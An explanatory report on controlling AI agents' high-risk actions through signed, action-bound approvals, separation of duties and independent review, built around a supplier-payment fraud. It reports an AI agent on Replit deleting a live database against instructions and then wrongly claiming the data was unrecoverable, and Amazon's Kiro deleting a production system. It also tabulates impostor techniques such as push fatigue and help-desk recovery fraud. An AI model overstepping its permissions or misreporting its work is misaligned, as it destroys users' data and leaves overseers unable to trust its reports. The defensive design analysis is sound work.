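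The right to approve should end when the job does. Suppose the finance manager moves to the sales department on 1 June. The personnel system shows the move that morning, but the payment system may have its own list of approvers, and the manager's phone is still registered. Booth and colleagues are considering SCIM, among other standards, for agents. They describe it as a way to automate creating, updating and removing identities across systems, and a company can also use it for its staff.

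Bertocci and Campbell describe two ways for a payment system to check a token. It can read the signed contents itself or ask the login server whether the token is still active. Reading the contents is faster, but a token issued at 10:00 may keep working after the company removes the manager's rights at 10:05. For large payments, asking the server is worth the delay.

A departing manager may also leave behind approvals that the software hasn't yet acted on and standing permissions granted to agents. The software should check the approver's rights again when the action runs, and somebody should review the standing permissions during the handover. If nobody else can approve payments while a manager is on holiday for two weeks in August, the manager will be tempted to leave the key and its PIN with a colleague. A named deputy with a separate key avoids that.

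### The supplier payment from request to release

A company could combine these standards for the $48,000 payment. For any payment above $10,000, or to an account less than 30 days old, it might require the finance manager to have authenticated at AAL3 within the previous two minutes.

1. The agent submits the payment under its own identity. The payment system finds that the rule applies, refuses the request and states what authentication it needs.
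2. An approval service that the agent can't control looks up who may approve the payment. It then sends a CIBA request to the finance manager's phone.
3. The manager sees the supplier, the amount and the new account number, and phones the supplier on the number in the original contract.
4. If the supplier confirms the change, the manager approves the payment and unlocks a passkey on the phone with a fingerprint. The passkey is one that the phone can't copy elsewhere.
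5. The login server issues a token that records how and when the manager authenticated. It sends the token to the approval service, which presents it to the payment system.
6. The payment system checks the method, the time and the manager's current rights, and then releases the payment.
7. The log records the agent, the clerk, the manager, the passkey, the time and the payment details.

The manager authenticates after the phone call. If the fingerprint came first and the call took ten minutes, the authentication would be too old by the time the payment system checked it.

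The agent never receives the token, because the token carries the manager's authority. With it, the agent could make a different payment within the two minutes, unless the company had also tied the approval to this specific payment.

If the email came from a fraudster, the supplier will say on the phone that it hasn't changed banks, and the manager will refuse.

### How impostors get past these checks

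Attackers often bypass a strong authenticator rather than try to break it. The table lists five common failures and the step each one defeats.

| Failure | Step it defeats | Countermeasure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated push prompts | Authentication | Require a passkey instead of a tap on "Allow", limit the number of prompts, and investigate unexpected ones |
| Deepfaked video call | Authentication, because nobody authenticates the person who gives the order | Accept orders only through the approval system, and call back on a known number |
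| Staff hired under false identities | Identity proofing | Check identity in person before granting the right to approve payments |
| Shared accounts | Issuing | Give each person and each agent separate credentials |
| Weak account recovery | Issuing, because an impostor receives a new authenticator | Repeat the original identity check, and suspend approval rights for a day or two after a reset |

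An attacker who already has someone's password can trigger one push login prompt after another until the victim is worn down and approves one. NIST compares this to the approval fatigue that agents cause when they ask for permission too often. Requiring a fingerprint makes an accidental approval less likely, but people can get used to giving a fingerprint too.

The engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, then made the transfers they asked for. The employee had real access to the payment system, so a stronger login for that person wouldn't have prevented the loss. Requiring executives to confirm their orders with their own passkeys would have helped. SP 800-63-4 adds controls against forged media, but it doesn't treat an ordinary video meeting between colleagues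 as an identity check, so a company needs its own rule for those meetings.

When someone gets a remote job under a stolen or invented identity, all the later steps can work as designed. The new employee receives a genuine key, enters the correct PIN and appears in the log under a false name. A company that checks junior staff lightly should therefore repeat the identity proofing when it promotes one of them to approve payments.

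When someone lends a password to an agent, the log no longer shows who approved a payment, just as with a shared login. NIST considers this a particular problem for financial transactions and health information, where organisations need to prove who authorised what.

An attacker can get around even the strongest authentication through account recovery. The attacker phones the help desk, claims to be the finance manager, and asks the staff to register a new phone because the old one is broken. If they agree after asking for a date of birth, the attacker has an authenticator that the payment system accepts as the manager's. A company that wants to test its approval step could start with such a call, which takes little effort and no technical skill.

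### Where the standards stand

A company can authenticate its finance manager with finished standards such as SP 800-63-4, RFC 9470, CIBA and passkeys. But standards bodies are still working out how to identify an agent and link its actions to the person who authorised them.

NIST's project on agent identity began with the concept paper that Booth and colleagues published in February 2026. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk in November. NCCoE has posted its summary of the comments on an online resource hub. *Back to the Future* also draws on those comments. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed in October as the second post in the series.

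The concept paper sets out plans for a practice guide, with an example system that NIST's cybersecurity centre would build in its laboratories from commercial products. The first version would cover agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. The laboratory project was still marked "planned" in the November listing, so companies don't yet have a NIST reference design to copy.

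Other organizations are at a similar stage. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents came up in several groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force's meeting in San Francisco. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be tied to a user's identity, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

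Some vendors already offer complete schemes. In March 2026, the security-key maker Yubico published an account of its work with IBM and the identity company Auth0, written with Naveen Kaul of IBM. IBM's agents propose actions, and a policy engine decides which of them need a person's approval. For those, Auth0 sends a CIBA request to the authorised decision maker, who can review and approve or reject it. High-risk approvals also require the person to tap a YubiKey. Kaul gives the example "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X."

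The design's main strength is that the agent cannot give the approval itself. Yubico says the tap proves that the approver is physically present and ties the approval to a specific verified identity. But a tap alone shows only that somebody touched the key. The link to a particular person depends on how carefully the company checked and issued the key, and on whether the key also requires a PIN or fingerprint. The account includes no test results.

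The scheme could also miss the supplier fraud. Its suggested triggers include transfers above a threshold and transactions with new counterparties, but the supplier isn't new and $48,000 may be below the threshold. The company would have to add new bank accounts as a trigger. Even then, a message as short as the $500,000 example would show the supplier's name but not the account number. Yubico's newer YubiKey 5.8 can sign individual actions, although Tech Times reports that it relies partly on a developer preview of a web standard.

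### What authentication can't establish

NIST's highest authentication level gives "very high confidence" that a person controls an authenticator. It doesn't measure whether that person read the request, understood it or felt able to refuse.

A finance manager's signature will be valid even if they mistook the approval prompt for a routine login, were under orders from the chief executive to clear the queue by noon, or suspected fraud but feared being blamed for a late payment. In the log, these approvals look the same as one from a manager who phoned the supplier first.

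## Tying the approval to one exact action

The finance manager's fingerprint shows who approved, but the company also has to establish what the manager approved. European payment law has a rule for this called dynamic linking. When a customer pays online, the bank's authentication code works only for the amount and payee the customer agreed to.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires dynamic linking for remote electronic payments, as the European Banking Authority (EBA) explains. A 2018 regulation supplies the details. Article 5, in the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, sets four requirements for banks and other payment companies:

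- The payer knows the amount and the payee.
- The code is specific to that amount and payee.
- The bank accepts the code only for the original amount and payee.
- Any change to either one makes the code invalid.

Barclaycard gives the example of a fraudster who intercepts a £100 payment, raises it to £1,000 and redirects it to someone else. With dynamic linking, the customer's code no longer works for the altered payment. The bank also has to protect the information on the payer's screen, since a correct code gives little protection if the payer saw a false amount. The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, and its recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018) mention both one-time passwords and digital signatures.

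Anyone who applies this rule to an agent has to decide what counts as the payee. The EBA's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking* records a question about whether part of the payee's identifier is enough for the code. For the $48,000 payment, the full account number is the safe choice, because the fraudster's email uses the supplier's real name.

Under Article 5, the code for a batch of payments has to match the total amount and the specified payees. In theory, someone could move $5,000 from one listed supplier to another without changing the total or the list of payees. So if the finance manager approves 40 invoices at once, the company should tie the approval to each amount and account. In another question to the EBA, the submitter worried about how to do this for a file with thousands of account numbers. One solution is a digital fingerprint of the whole file, described below.

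The EU is replacing these rules. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the new package on 29 October 2026. The new regulation will apply in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication. Berryman (2026) noted in early November, in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, that Parliament still had to vote and nothing was law yet. Merchants can charge a customer under a standing mandate without a new authentication each time. Berryman, who works in payments, reads the Council's text to mean that this exception doesn't cover purchases an agent makes because the customer asked for them (*An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, 2026).

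These rules cover payment companies, not the approval steps inside a customer's accounts department. The company can still apply the same principle to payments and extend it to actions with no amount or payee, such as deleting a database.

### Writing the action down

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme of this kind for AI agents. It is a proposal from one company, EMILIA Protocol, and not an adopted standard. Schrock published it as an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless updated, and the Internet Engineering Task Force's public tracker lists it as an individual submission. The latest revision cited here is dated 16 August 2026.

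The scheme starts with a complete record of the proposed action. "Pay the supplier" isn't enough, because the agent could still choose the account and the amount after the manager approves. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on approval for agents, makes the same point about goals such as "fix grades and notify everyone". An agent with that goal works out which grades to change and whom to notify while it is running. The lecture instead has the agent prepare an exact action, which a person then releases.

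For the supplier payment, the record could look like this:

| Part of the record | Supplier payment |
| --- | --- |
| Action | Release a payment |
| Target | Payment 3107 in the accounts payment system |
| Amount | 48000.00 USD |
| Account to credit | 5520118734 |
| Requester | Accounts agent |
| Rule that applies | Payments above $10,000, version 12 |
| Time of request | Monday, 3:00 p.m. |

Before sending this record to the manager, the software should check that the payment exists and that the agent is allowed to request it. The manager shouldn't have to review a request that the rules forbid.

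The software then computes a hash of the record, a short digital fingerprint. Schrock uses SHA-256, which turns a record of any length into 64 characters. The same record always produces the same hash, and the scheme relies on nobody being able to construct a different record with the same hash.

Every program has to write the record in exactly the same format, because even an extra space changes the hash. The draft uses a published standard that fixes details such as the order of the fields. The company also has to set its own conventions, such as whether to write the amount as "48000" or "48000.00". If two programs write it differently, the hashes won't match, and the payment system might refuse a genuine payment.

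Schrock allows a record to contain a hash of a sensitive value, such as an account number, instead of the value. This keeps the number out of long-lived logs. The manager still needs to see the number, because nobody can compare a hash with an invoice.

### Showing and signing the same record

The manager's device should build the text on the screen from the record that the software hashed. If the agent wrote the text separately, it might describe the request as "routine payment to a regular supplier" while the record contained a new account number, and the manager would sign the record without seeing that number.

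Schrock lets the agent add a reason of up to 280 characters. The device must show it as plain text, separately from the payment details, and label it as an unverified claim. A convincing reason from the agent may not reduce the number of approvals the company's rules require. For the highest-risk actions, Schrock also requires a second display, from an independent source, that shows the amount and the account. Besides accurate text, the manager needs context, such as the supplier's previous account number.

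If the manager approves, their key signs a short package of data that contains the hash. In the draft, the package includes:

- the hash of the action, so that the approval can't release a different payment
- a random one-time number, so that nobody can use the approval twice
- an expiry time, which is 15 minutes after issue in Schrock's example
- a hash of the rules in force, so that an approval under version 12 doesn't satisfy version 13
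- the name of the system that may accept the approval
- the identifiers of the requester and the reviewer.

The draft uses two random numbers, one for the individual signature and one that identifies the whole approval. The second must come from the payment system or another component that the payment system trusts.

The company can use the manager's passkey for the signature. The passkey signs a hash of the package instead of the random challenge it would sign at a login, so a single fingerprint authenticates the manager and approves this particular payment. Schrock has the manager sign refusals too, so the company has equally good evidence of those.

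Fifteen minutes may be too short, because the payment has to run before the approval expires and the manager may need ten minutes just to reach the supplier by phone. A company that holds all payments until five o'clock needs an expiry time after five. But a longer approval leaves more time for things to change before the payment runs, which makes the final check more important.

A company can build a simpler version without adopting the draft. In the sample code from UT Austin, an approval contains the hash, the approver's name, two timestamps and a one-time number. The code does not sign approvals, so anyone who can write to the approvals database could forge one. That may be acceptable for publishing a quiz, but a payment system should require the signature. Some of the parts are available commercially. Auth0's *Asynchronous Authorization* describes how to send structured transaction details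 to the approver's phone with CIBA.

### Checking again when the payment runs

Just before releasing the money, the payment system has to compare the payment with the approval:

1. It writes out the payment it is about to make in the agreed format and computes the hash.
2. It compares that hash with the one the manager signed.
3. It verifies the signature, using a list of approvers that the agent can't edit.
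4. It checks the expiry time, the version of the rules and the one-time number.
5. It checks the facts behind the decision, such as whether the invoice is still unpaid.
6. It marks the approval as used and releases the payment.

Suppose that someone changes the last digit of the account number after the manager has signed. The hashes in this table are invented:

| | What the manager signed | What the system is about to pay |
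| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | 48000.00 USD | 48000.00 USD |
| Account | 5520118734 | 5520118731 |
| Hash | 9b41…e07c | 27fd…13a8 |

The hashes don't match, so the payment system rejects the payment. Replacing the old hash in the approval with the new one also fails, because the manager's signature doesn't match the altered approval. To pay the other account, the agent has to send a new request, and the manager sees the new account number.

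This also stops the earlier fraud in which the agent changed the supplier's bank details after the manager approved the payment. With the account number in the record, the hashes would differ and the system would refuse the payment.

Legitimate changes invalidate an approval too. If the supplier grants a $50 discount, the manager must approve $47,950 as a new payment. To let small differences through, somebody would have to define "small", and the software would have to apply that definition correctly to every field. UT Austin recommends stopping and preparing a new request whenever something changes. The software can make this less annoying by reporting what changed and drafting the new request for the manager.

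Two copies of the request may arrive at the same moment, so the system should check whether the approval has been used and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Schrock notes that this works only across servers that share the same list of used approvals. If a backup server kept its own list, both servers could accept the same approval and pay the supplier twice.

Sometimes the system can't complete a check, for example because the list of approvers is offline. The draft treats this as a separate result, "indeterminate", which never counts as a pass. If the connection is lost just after the release, the approval doesn't permit a second attempt, so somebody should ask the bank whether the money went out before anyone tries again.

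The check can't correct a mistake that was already in the record when the manager signed it. If the record contained the fraudster's account number, the payment system will send the $48,000 to that account.

### Putting the check where the action happens

An agent can ignore a written instruction. In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a programming platform, ran a destructive command that erased a live database belonging to SaaStr, a business community. Records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies disappeared. The user had repeatedly told the agent not to change any code, but it still had credentials for the database. The agent then told the user that the data could not be recovered, but restoring it worked. UT Austin uses this case to show the difference between instructions and enforcement.

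If the database had required a signed approval for that exact change, it wouldn't have mattered that the agent ignored the instruction. Schrock distinguishes three arrangements, which would work as follows for the accounts agent.

In the strongest arrangement, the payment system verifies the approval, so only someone who controls that system can bypass the check. A weaker arrangement puts a gateway between the agent and the payment system. The gateway protects well against the agent's mistakes and against malicious text in an email, but someone who controls its code can bypass it. In the weakest arrangement, payments run independently and the company only collects approvals for its auditors, which may be useful as evidence but don't stop unapproved payments.

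Many companies use a payment service that can't verify such signatures, and for them a gateway is the realistic choice. The gateway should hold the only credential that can release payments. If the agent has a copy, or can find one in a configuration file, it can call the payment service directly.

The approval prompts in an agent product may not cover the programs the agent writes. Suppose the clerk asks a programming agent for a script that pays small invoices every night. The prompts apply while the agent is writing the script, but no prompt appears when the script runs by itself at 2 a.m. and contacts the payment service. A check in the payment service or the gateway covers both the script and the agent.

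### When a command's text doesn't reveal its effect

A payment is easier to approve than a command because the payment's record describes almost everything that matters. The command "Run month_end.sh" only names a script, and the script's contents determine what happens. If the manager approves the command on Monday and somebody edits the script on Tuesday, the command will do something different, even though the command's text and hash are the same. More generally, the action that runs can differ from the one the reviewer saw.

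Including the script's contents in the approval closes part of this gap. In the example from UT Austin, a teacher approves the release of a quiz, and the record contains a hash of the questions. The software recomputes the hash before publishing the quiz. A company could do the same with month_end.sh, so that any edit would require a new approval.

But the script may start other programs or read a list of suppliers from a separate file, and the company would have to keep those from changing too. The script's effect can also depend on live data. A command to delete every customer account that has been inactive for a year might delete 12 accounts on Monday and 900 on Friday, even if nobody changed the command.

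It's usually better to approve the result than the command. The script can list the 12 accounts without deleting them, and the manager can approve that list. A second program that can only delete accounts on an approved list then deletes them. If the company can't tell in advance what a command will do, an exact hash of its text gives false reassurance, and the software should block the command or confine it to a sandbox.

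### What a receipt leaves unproved

After the payment system has used the approval, Schrock's scheme combines the record, the signature and a log entry into a "receipt", which an auditor can verify later without access to the company's systems. Schrock explicitly states what the receipt doesn't prove.

A valid receipt doesn't show that the manager understood the payment, or that the payment was safe or legal. An optional extension can show which text the software prepared for the screen, but not that it appeared there.

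The receipt shows that a key registered to the finance manager's identifier signed the payment, but it doesn't identify a natural person. Linking the identifier to a person depends on the company's identity proofing and its directory of approvers. Schrock wants the company, not the approval vendor, to control that directory, because a vendor that controlled it could register its own key under the manager's name.

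A receipt also doesn't prove that the money reached the supplier. And somebody who steals the manager's key in June could sign a false approval dated May. The August revision states that an ordinary signature can't rule this out. The company needs independent evidence of when the approval existed, such as an entry in a log that another organisation keeps.

The proofs and tests so far cover the software and don't measure how well people judge the requests. Schrock reports machine-checked proofs that, within the formal model, nobody can use an approval twice or approve their own request. The proofs make simplifying assumptions and don't cover the internal workings of passkeys. The newest part of the scheme, the format for checking an approval before execution, has one reference program and 27 test cases, all from the same project.

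### What to keep for a later investigation

An investigator who opens the file a year later should be able to reconstruct the decision without relying on anyone's memory or on the agent's account of events. The fields in Schrock's receipt and the list from UT Austin suggest keeping the following for each request:

- the complete action record, including the amount and the full account number, or a protected copy of any value that the record contains only as a hash
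- the text on the reviewer's screen, with any reason that the agent gave
- the requester: which agent, and on whose behalf it acted
- the reviewer's identifier, the key they used, and proof that the key was valid at the time
- the decision and the signature, for refusals as well as approvals
- the version of the rules that applied, with the rules themselves
- the times of the request, the signature, the expiry and the execution
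- the result of each check at execution, and which system carried it out
- the outcome, such as the bank's reference number and the account that the bank credited.

Cloudflare's sample audit table would leave out most of this. Saving the text shown on the screen is particularly useful in a dispute. If the manager insists that the request showed the old account number, the company can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme for purchases by agents, similarly creates records that can show what information each participant received, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026).

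Evidence of the outcome should come from the bank or another outside system, because the agent's own report that it paid the supplier could be false, as an agent's statement was in the Replit case. If the bank credited a different account from the one approved, an alarm should go off the same day, while it may still be possible to recall the money.

The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records, and ideally neither should the people who run the approval system. Schrock's log links its entries by hashes so an auditor can detect later changes. The log operator could still show different versions to different people, so the draft recommends that independent parties also sign the log.

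Detailed records carry a privacy risk because an agent's stated reason may contain customer data or fragments of a confidential email. Schrock recommends a standard reason code where one is sufficient. The company also has to decide who may read the records and when to delete them. For payments, it makes sense to keep the records at least as long as someone could still dispute the transaction.

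## Keeping the requester and the reviewer apart

An approval record can be correct in every field even though the same person requested and approved the $48,000 payment. Separation of duties, an old bookkeeping rule, exists to prevent one person from doing both, but AI agents make the rule easy to break without noticing.

### From paper vouchers to security standards

*Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) describes how a company issues a cheque. One clerk prepares a voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a different clerk issues the cheque. All three would have to conspire to steal the money. A clerk may prepare one voucher and issue the cheque for another, but may not do both for the same voucher. The software enforces this by keeping each voucher's history in the voucher's own record. If Tom prepared the voucher, the software rejects his attempt to issue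 the cheque.

Computer security has a broader version called separation of privilege. In 1973, Roger Needham pointed out that a lock with two keys is as useful in a computer system as on a safe-deposit box. Different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open the lock.

Clark and Wilson brought the bookkeeping rule into computer security in 1987, with a model in which staff change records only through certified transactions. Sandhu objects that their original paper relied on fixed roles and ignored the common case of a supervisor who stands in for a clerk at lunchtime. The supervisor may prepare a voucher but must not then approve the same voucher.

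Under control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation identifies the duties it needs to separate and sets access rights to match. The people who administer access rights shouldn't also administer the audit function. Control AC-3(2), in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, requires dual authorization for commands the organisation chooses. The EU's AI Act also has a two-person rule for some biometric identifications.

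Separation of duties protects against mistakes, fraud and stolen accounts. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* gives the usual reasons for the first two: a second person often catches the first one's errors, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. A thief who steals a clerk's password can request a payment but can't approve it. These protections all depend on the second person examining the request.

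### When the user approves the agent's request

An agent acts for whoever instructed it. If a clerk tells an accounts agent to pay a bill and then clicks "Allow" when the agent asks for permission, the clerk has approved their own request. The approval prompt may make it look as though two parties were involved, even though the clerk was the only person.

The clerk's confirmation is still useful, because the clerk knows what they asked for. It protects against different problems than the finance manager's approval does:

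| Problem | Clerk confirms | Finance manager approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent misunderstands the clerk | Good protection | Some, if the manager knows what the clerk wanted |
| The clerk makes a mistake | Little | Some |
| The clerk is dishonest | None | Some, unless the manager takes part |
| A thief uses the clerk's account | None | Some |
| A fraudulent email deceives the clerk | Little | Good, if the manager phones the supplier |

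A company can ask the clerk and then the manager to approve, but should count only the manager's approval towards the requirement. It also shouldn't assume that users check carefully. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. Although 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before committing it.

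To enforce the rule, the software has to identify the person the agent is acting for. Schrock forbids the initiator of an action from approving it, but defines the initiator as the entity that proposes the action, typically the agent. Software that compared only the initiator's and approver's identifiers would treat the accounts agent as the requester and the clerk as the reviewer, and would let the clerk approve. The request therefore also needs to include the clerk's identity. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, it has to pass on the clerk's identity too.

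Sandhu extends the rule to related records, so a supervisor who opened an account shouldn't approve cheques drawn on it. For the supplier payment, this suggests that one person should approve the new bank details and another the first payment to that account. If the finance manager approves both, the fraudster has to deceive only one person.

### GitHub's rules for Copilot

GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code, applies separation of duties to its own agent, Copilot. Copilot submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if a repository requires approvals, an approval from the user who asked Copilot for the change doesn't count, so another reviewer has to approve it.

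The rule has no effect in a repository that doesn't require approvals. It also covers only merging, and some code can run before then. GitHub's workflows are automated scripts that may have access to passwords and other secrets. By default, they don't run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows", although repository owners can turn this check off. Whoever clicks the button should first look for changes to the workflow files, because a harmful script could leak a password before anyone approves the merge.

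GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes an option, added in September 2026, that allows a software reviewer to supply the approval. Each Copilot review now assesses whether the change is ready to approve. That assessment doesn't count towards the approval requirement by itself, but an administrator can allow Copilot to submit an approval that does. The option is off by default, and an administrator can restrict it to certain file paths, such as documentation. GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval if someone pushes new code afterwards, as it would a person's.

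A team that turns this on should test whether Copilot's approval counts on a change that Copilot wrote. If it does and the repository requires only one approval, a user could ask Copilot for a change and merge it without a second person seeing it. Requiring two approvals, or limiting Copilot's to low-risk files, would prevent that.

### Whether an AI reviewer is independent of an AI author

A reviewer is independent if the author's making a mistake doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss it. Two copies of one model probably don't meet this standard, because a model that doesn't recognise a security flaw when it writes code may not recognise it when it reviews the code either. Using another company's model as the reviewer may help, but models trained on similar material can share mistakes.

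Shared information causes the same problem even when the models are different. If the accounts agent and an AI reviewer both rely on the supplier's email, the fraudster can deceive both with one message. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer, as Anthropic does with its classifier, removes one way for the agent's mistakes to reach the reviewer. A reviewer that could also look up the supplier's account number in a trusted register would have information that the fraudster didn't write.

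Who controls the reviewer also matters. In 1990, Sandhu argued that three separate programs should prepare, approve and issue a cheque, and that no one programmer should be able to modify all three. Others thought that separation was pointless once software made the decisions, and that one program could do all three steps if its programmer didn't use it in production. In the accounts department, Sandhu's rule would mean that whoever writes the agent's instructions can't also edit the AI reviewer's instructions.

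AI reviewers have some advantages over a colleague because they don't get tired, owe the requester a favour or fear the requester's boss. They can add a useful check, but a company that needs a second person to answer for a payment still has to appoint one.

### The Amazon outages

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which disrupted the system for 13 hours. AWS had treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and given the tools the same permissions.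 Such changes would normally require a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it in this case.

In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. A spokesperson later told GeekWire the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

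The accounts differ on how much AI contributed, but in each, one engineer had enough access to disrupt a live system, and the agent could use that access. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before any action. But that prompt goes to the developer using Kiro, so the engineer would have been approving their own request. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

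Amazon then made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. A colleague who approves an engineer's access to a live system for an hour also hasn't seen the commands that will be run in that time, which could include one that deletes the system.

The second dispute followed outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's sign-off for all AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, announced the requirement by email, and that Amazon denied there was such a requirement. Amazon later repeated the denial in a public statement.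 According to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Amazon did promise "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, in internal documents obtained by CNBC. It is unclear from the public record whether the sign-off rule ever took effect, so we can't use the case to judge whether such a rule works.

Amazon says only one of the outages involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Senior sign-off might not have prevented this, because a senior engineer checking the advice against the same wiki would have found that it matched.

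### Citibank's three approvals

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also mistakenly sent them almost $894 million of its own money, which paid off a loan that wasn't due until 2023 (Insurance Journal, *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken Revlon Wire Transfer*, 2022). Three people had to approve the transfer under a "six-eye" procedure (Conaway, *A "Black Swan" event*, 2021).

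The bank's software had to process the loan principal as part of a restructuring, but the money was supposed to go to an internal account. Cadwalader explains that the software sent payments out of the bank unless someone overrode that default. The instructions required staff to set three fields, but according to BTW Media, all three people thought that setting "PRINCIPAL" alone was enough. The final warning on the screen didn't show the total amount or say that the principal would leave the bank.

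Citibank discovered the error the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and a federal court ruled that they could keep it. Loeb & Loeb (2022) report that an appeals court reversed the decision more than two years after the transfer.

The three people had separate roles, but they shared a mistaken belief, and nothing on the screen gave them reason to question it. A fourth person with the same training and the same screen would probably have approved too. Someone who compared the total leaving the bank with the expected $7.8 million would have seen that it was more than 100 times too large.

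Measuring the benefit of the six-eye procedure requires examining many checks, including routine ones. One spectacular failure doesn't show that the procedure was useless, because the errors it stopped didn't make the news.

### Double-checking medication

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk drugs. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers watch nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 received an independent one, in which the second nurse worked without information from the first. In 3,296 cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the calculated dose and asking for agreement. Among the doses that required a double-check, the researchers found no significant difference in errors between those that received one and those that received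 an incomplete check or none.

This was an observational study, and only 231 of the required checks were incomplete or missing, so it can't rule out a modest benefit. It also provides little evidence about independent checks, because it included so few.

A small randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018) was more encouraging. Nurses checking alone noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug 54% of the time, while pairs noticed it 100% of the time. Single nurses caught a wrong dose that depended on the patient's weight 9% of the time and pairs caught it 33% of the time, so two thirds of the double-checks still missed it.

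An approval screen can create the same problem as a nurse who announces the answer before a colleague has checked it. A director who sees "Finance manager: approved" above the payment details may check them less carefully or look for reasons to agree. It's better to hide the manager's decision until the director has recorded their own. The director should also look up the account number instead of taking it from the manager's notes.

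### How much a second reviewer adds

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on how often each reviewer misses a harmful request and how often both miss the same one. Let q be the chance that a reviewer misses a harmful request, assumed equal for both, and let m be the chance that both miss it.

Give each reviewer a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The variance of each score is q(1 − q), and the covariance of the two scores is m − q². Their correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by the variance:

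ρ = (m − q²) / (q(1 − q))

Solving for m gives the chance that both miss:

m = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If the reviewers' misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and m is q². If they always miss the same requests, ρ is 1 and m is q, so the second reviewer adds nothing. In one large test, reviewers missed 86.4% of harmful requests. The table shows what a second reviewer would add at that miss rate, and at an imaginary miss rate of 20%:

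| Reviewers | Catch rate if each misses 86.4% | Catch rate if each misses 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 14% | 80% |
| Two, fully correlated (ρ = 1) | 14% | 80% |
| Two, partly correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 19% | 88% |
| Two, independent (ρ = 0) | 25% | 96% |

At the higher miss rate, two independent reviewers would still let through about three quarters of the harmful requests. At the lower rate, adding a second independent reviewer reduces the share that gets through from 20% to 4%. Dual authorization therefore works best when each reviewer is already good at catching harmful requests, and it can't fix a process in which people approve almost everything.

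The calculation also assumes that people check just as carefully when they know someone else is checking. If they don't, the benefit can disappear. For example, if two independent reviewers' catch rates each fall from 13.6% to 7%, together they catch about as much as one reviewer working alone.

A company can estimate ρ with seeded requests. Suppose it sends the same 200 to two reviewers, who decide separately. Each misses 160, so q is 0.8, and both miss 144 of the same requests, so m is 0.72. The formula gives ρ = (0.72 − 0.64) / 0.16 = 0.5. An estimate from so few tests is rough, but it would reveal a pair who nearly always make the same mistakes.

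A second reviewer also increases false refusals. If either reviewer can block a request and each wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, two independent reviewers together refuse almost 10%. In a batch of 200 genuine changes of bank details, false refusals would rise from 10 to about 20. The reviews would take twice as much reviewer time, which might do more good if one person used it to phone suppliers.

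It makes sense to reserve dual authorization for a few very high-stakes actions and to have the two people check different things. For a large payment to a new account, the finance manager could phone the supplier while the director compares the amount with the contract and the day's expected total. One false belief is then less likely to mislead both.

### How separation erodes

Even if the software always requires a second person, that person can gradually stop being an independent check.

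If the clerk and the finance manager both report to a director who wants the bills paid by noon, they are under the same pressure, and a fraudster who impersonates the director can influence both. For the largest payments, one approver should come from outside that reporting line, and the director shouldn't be able to punish a refusal.

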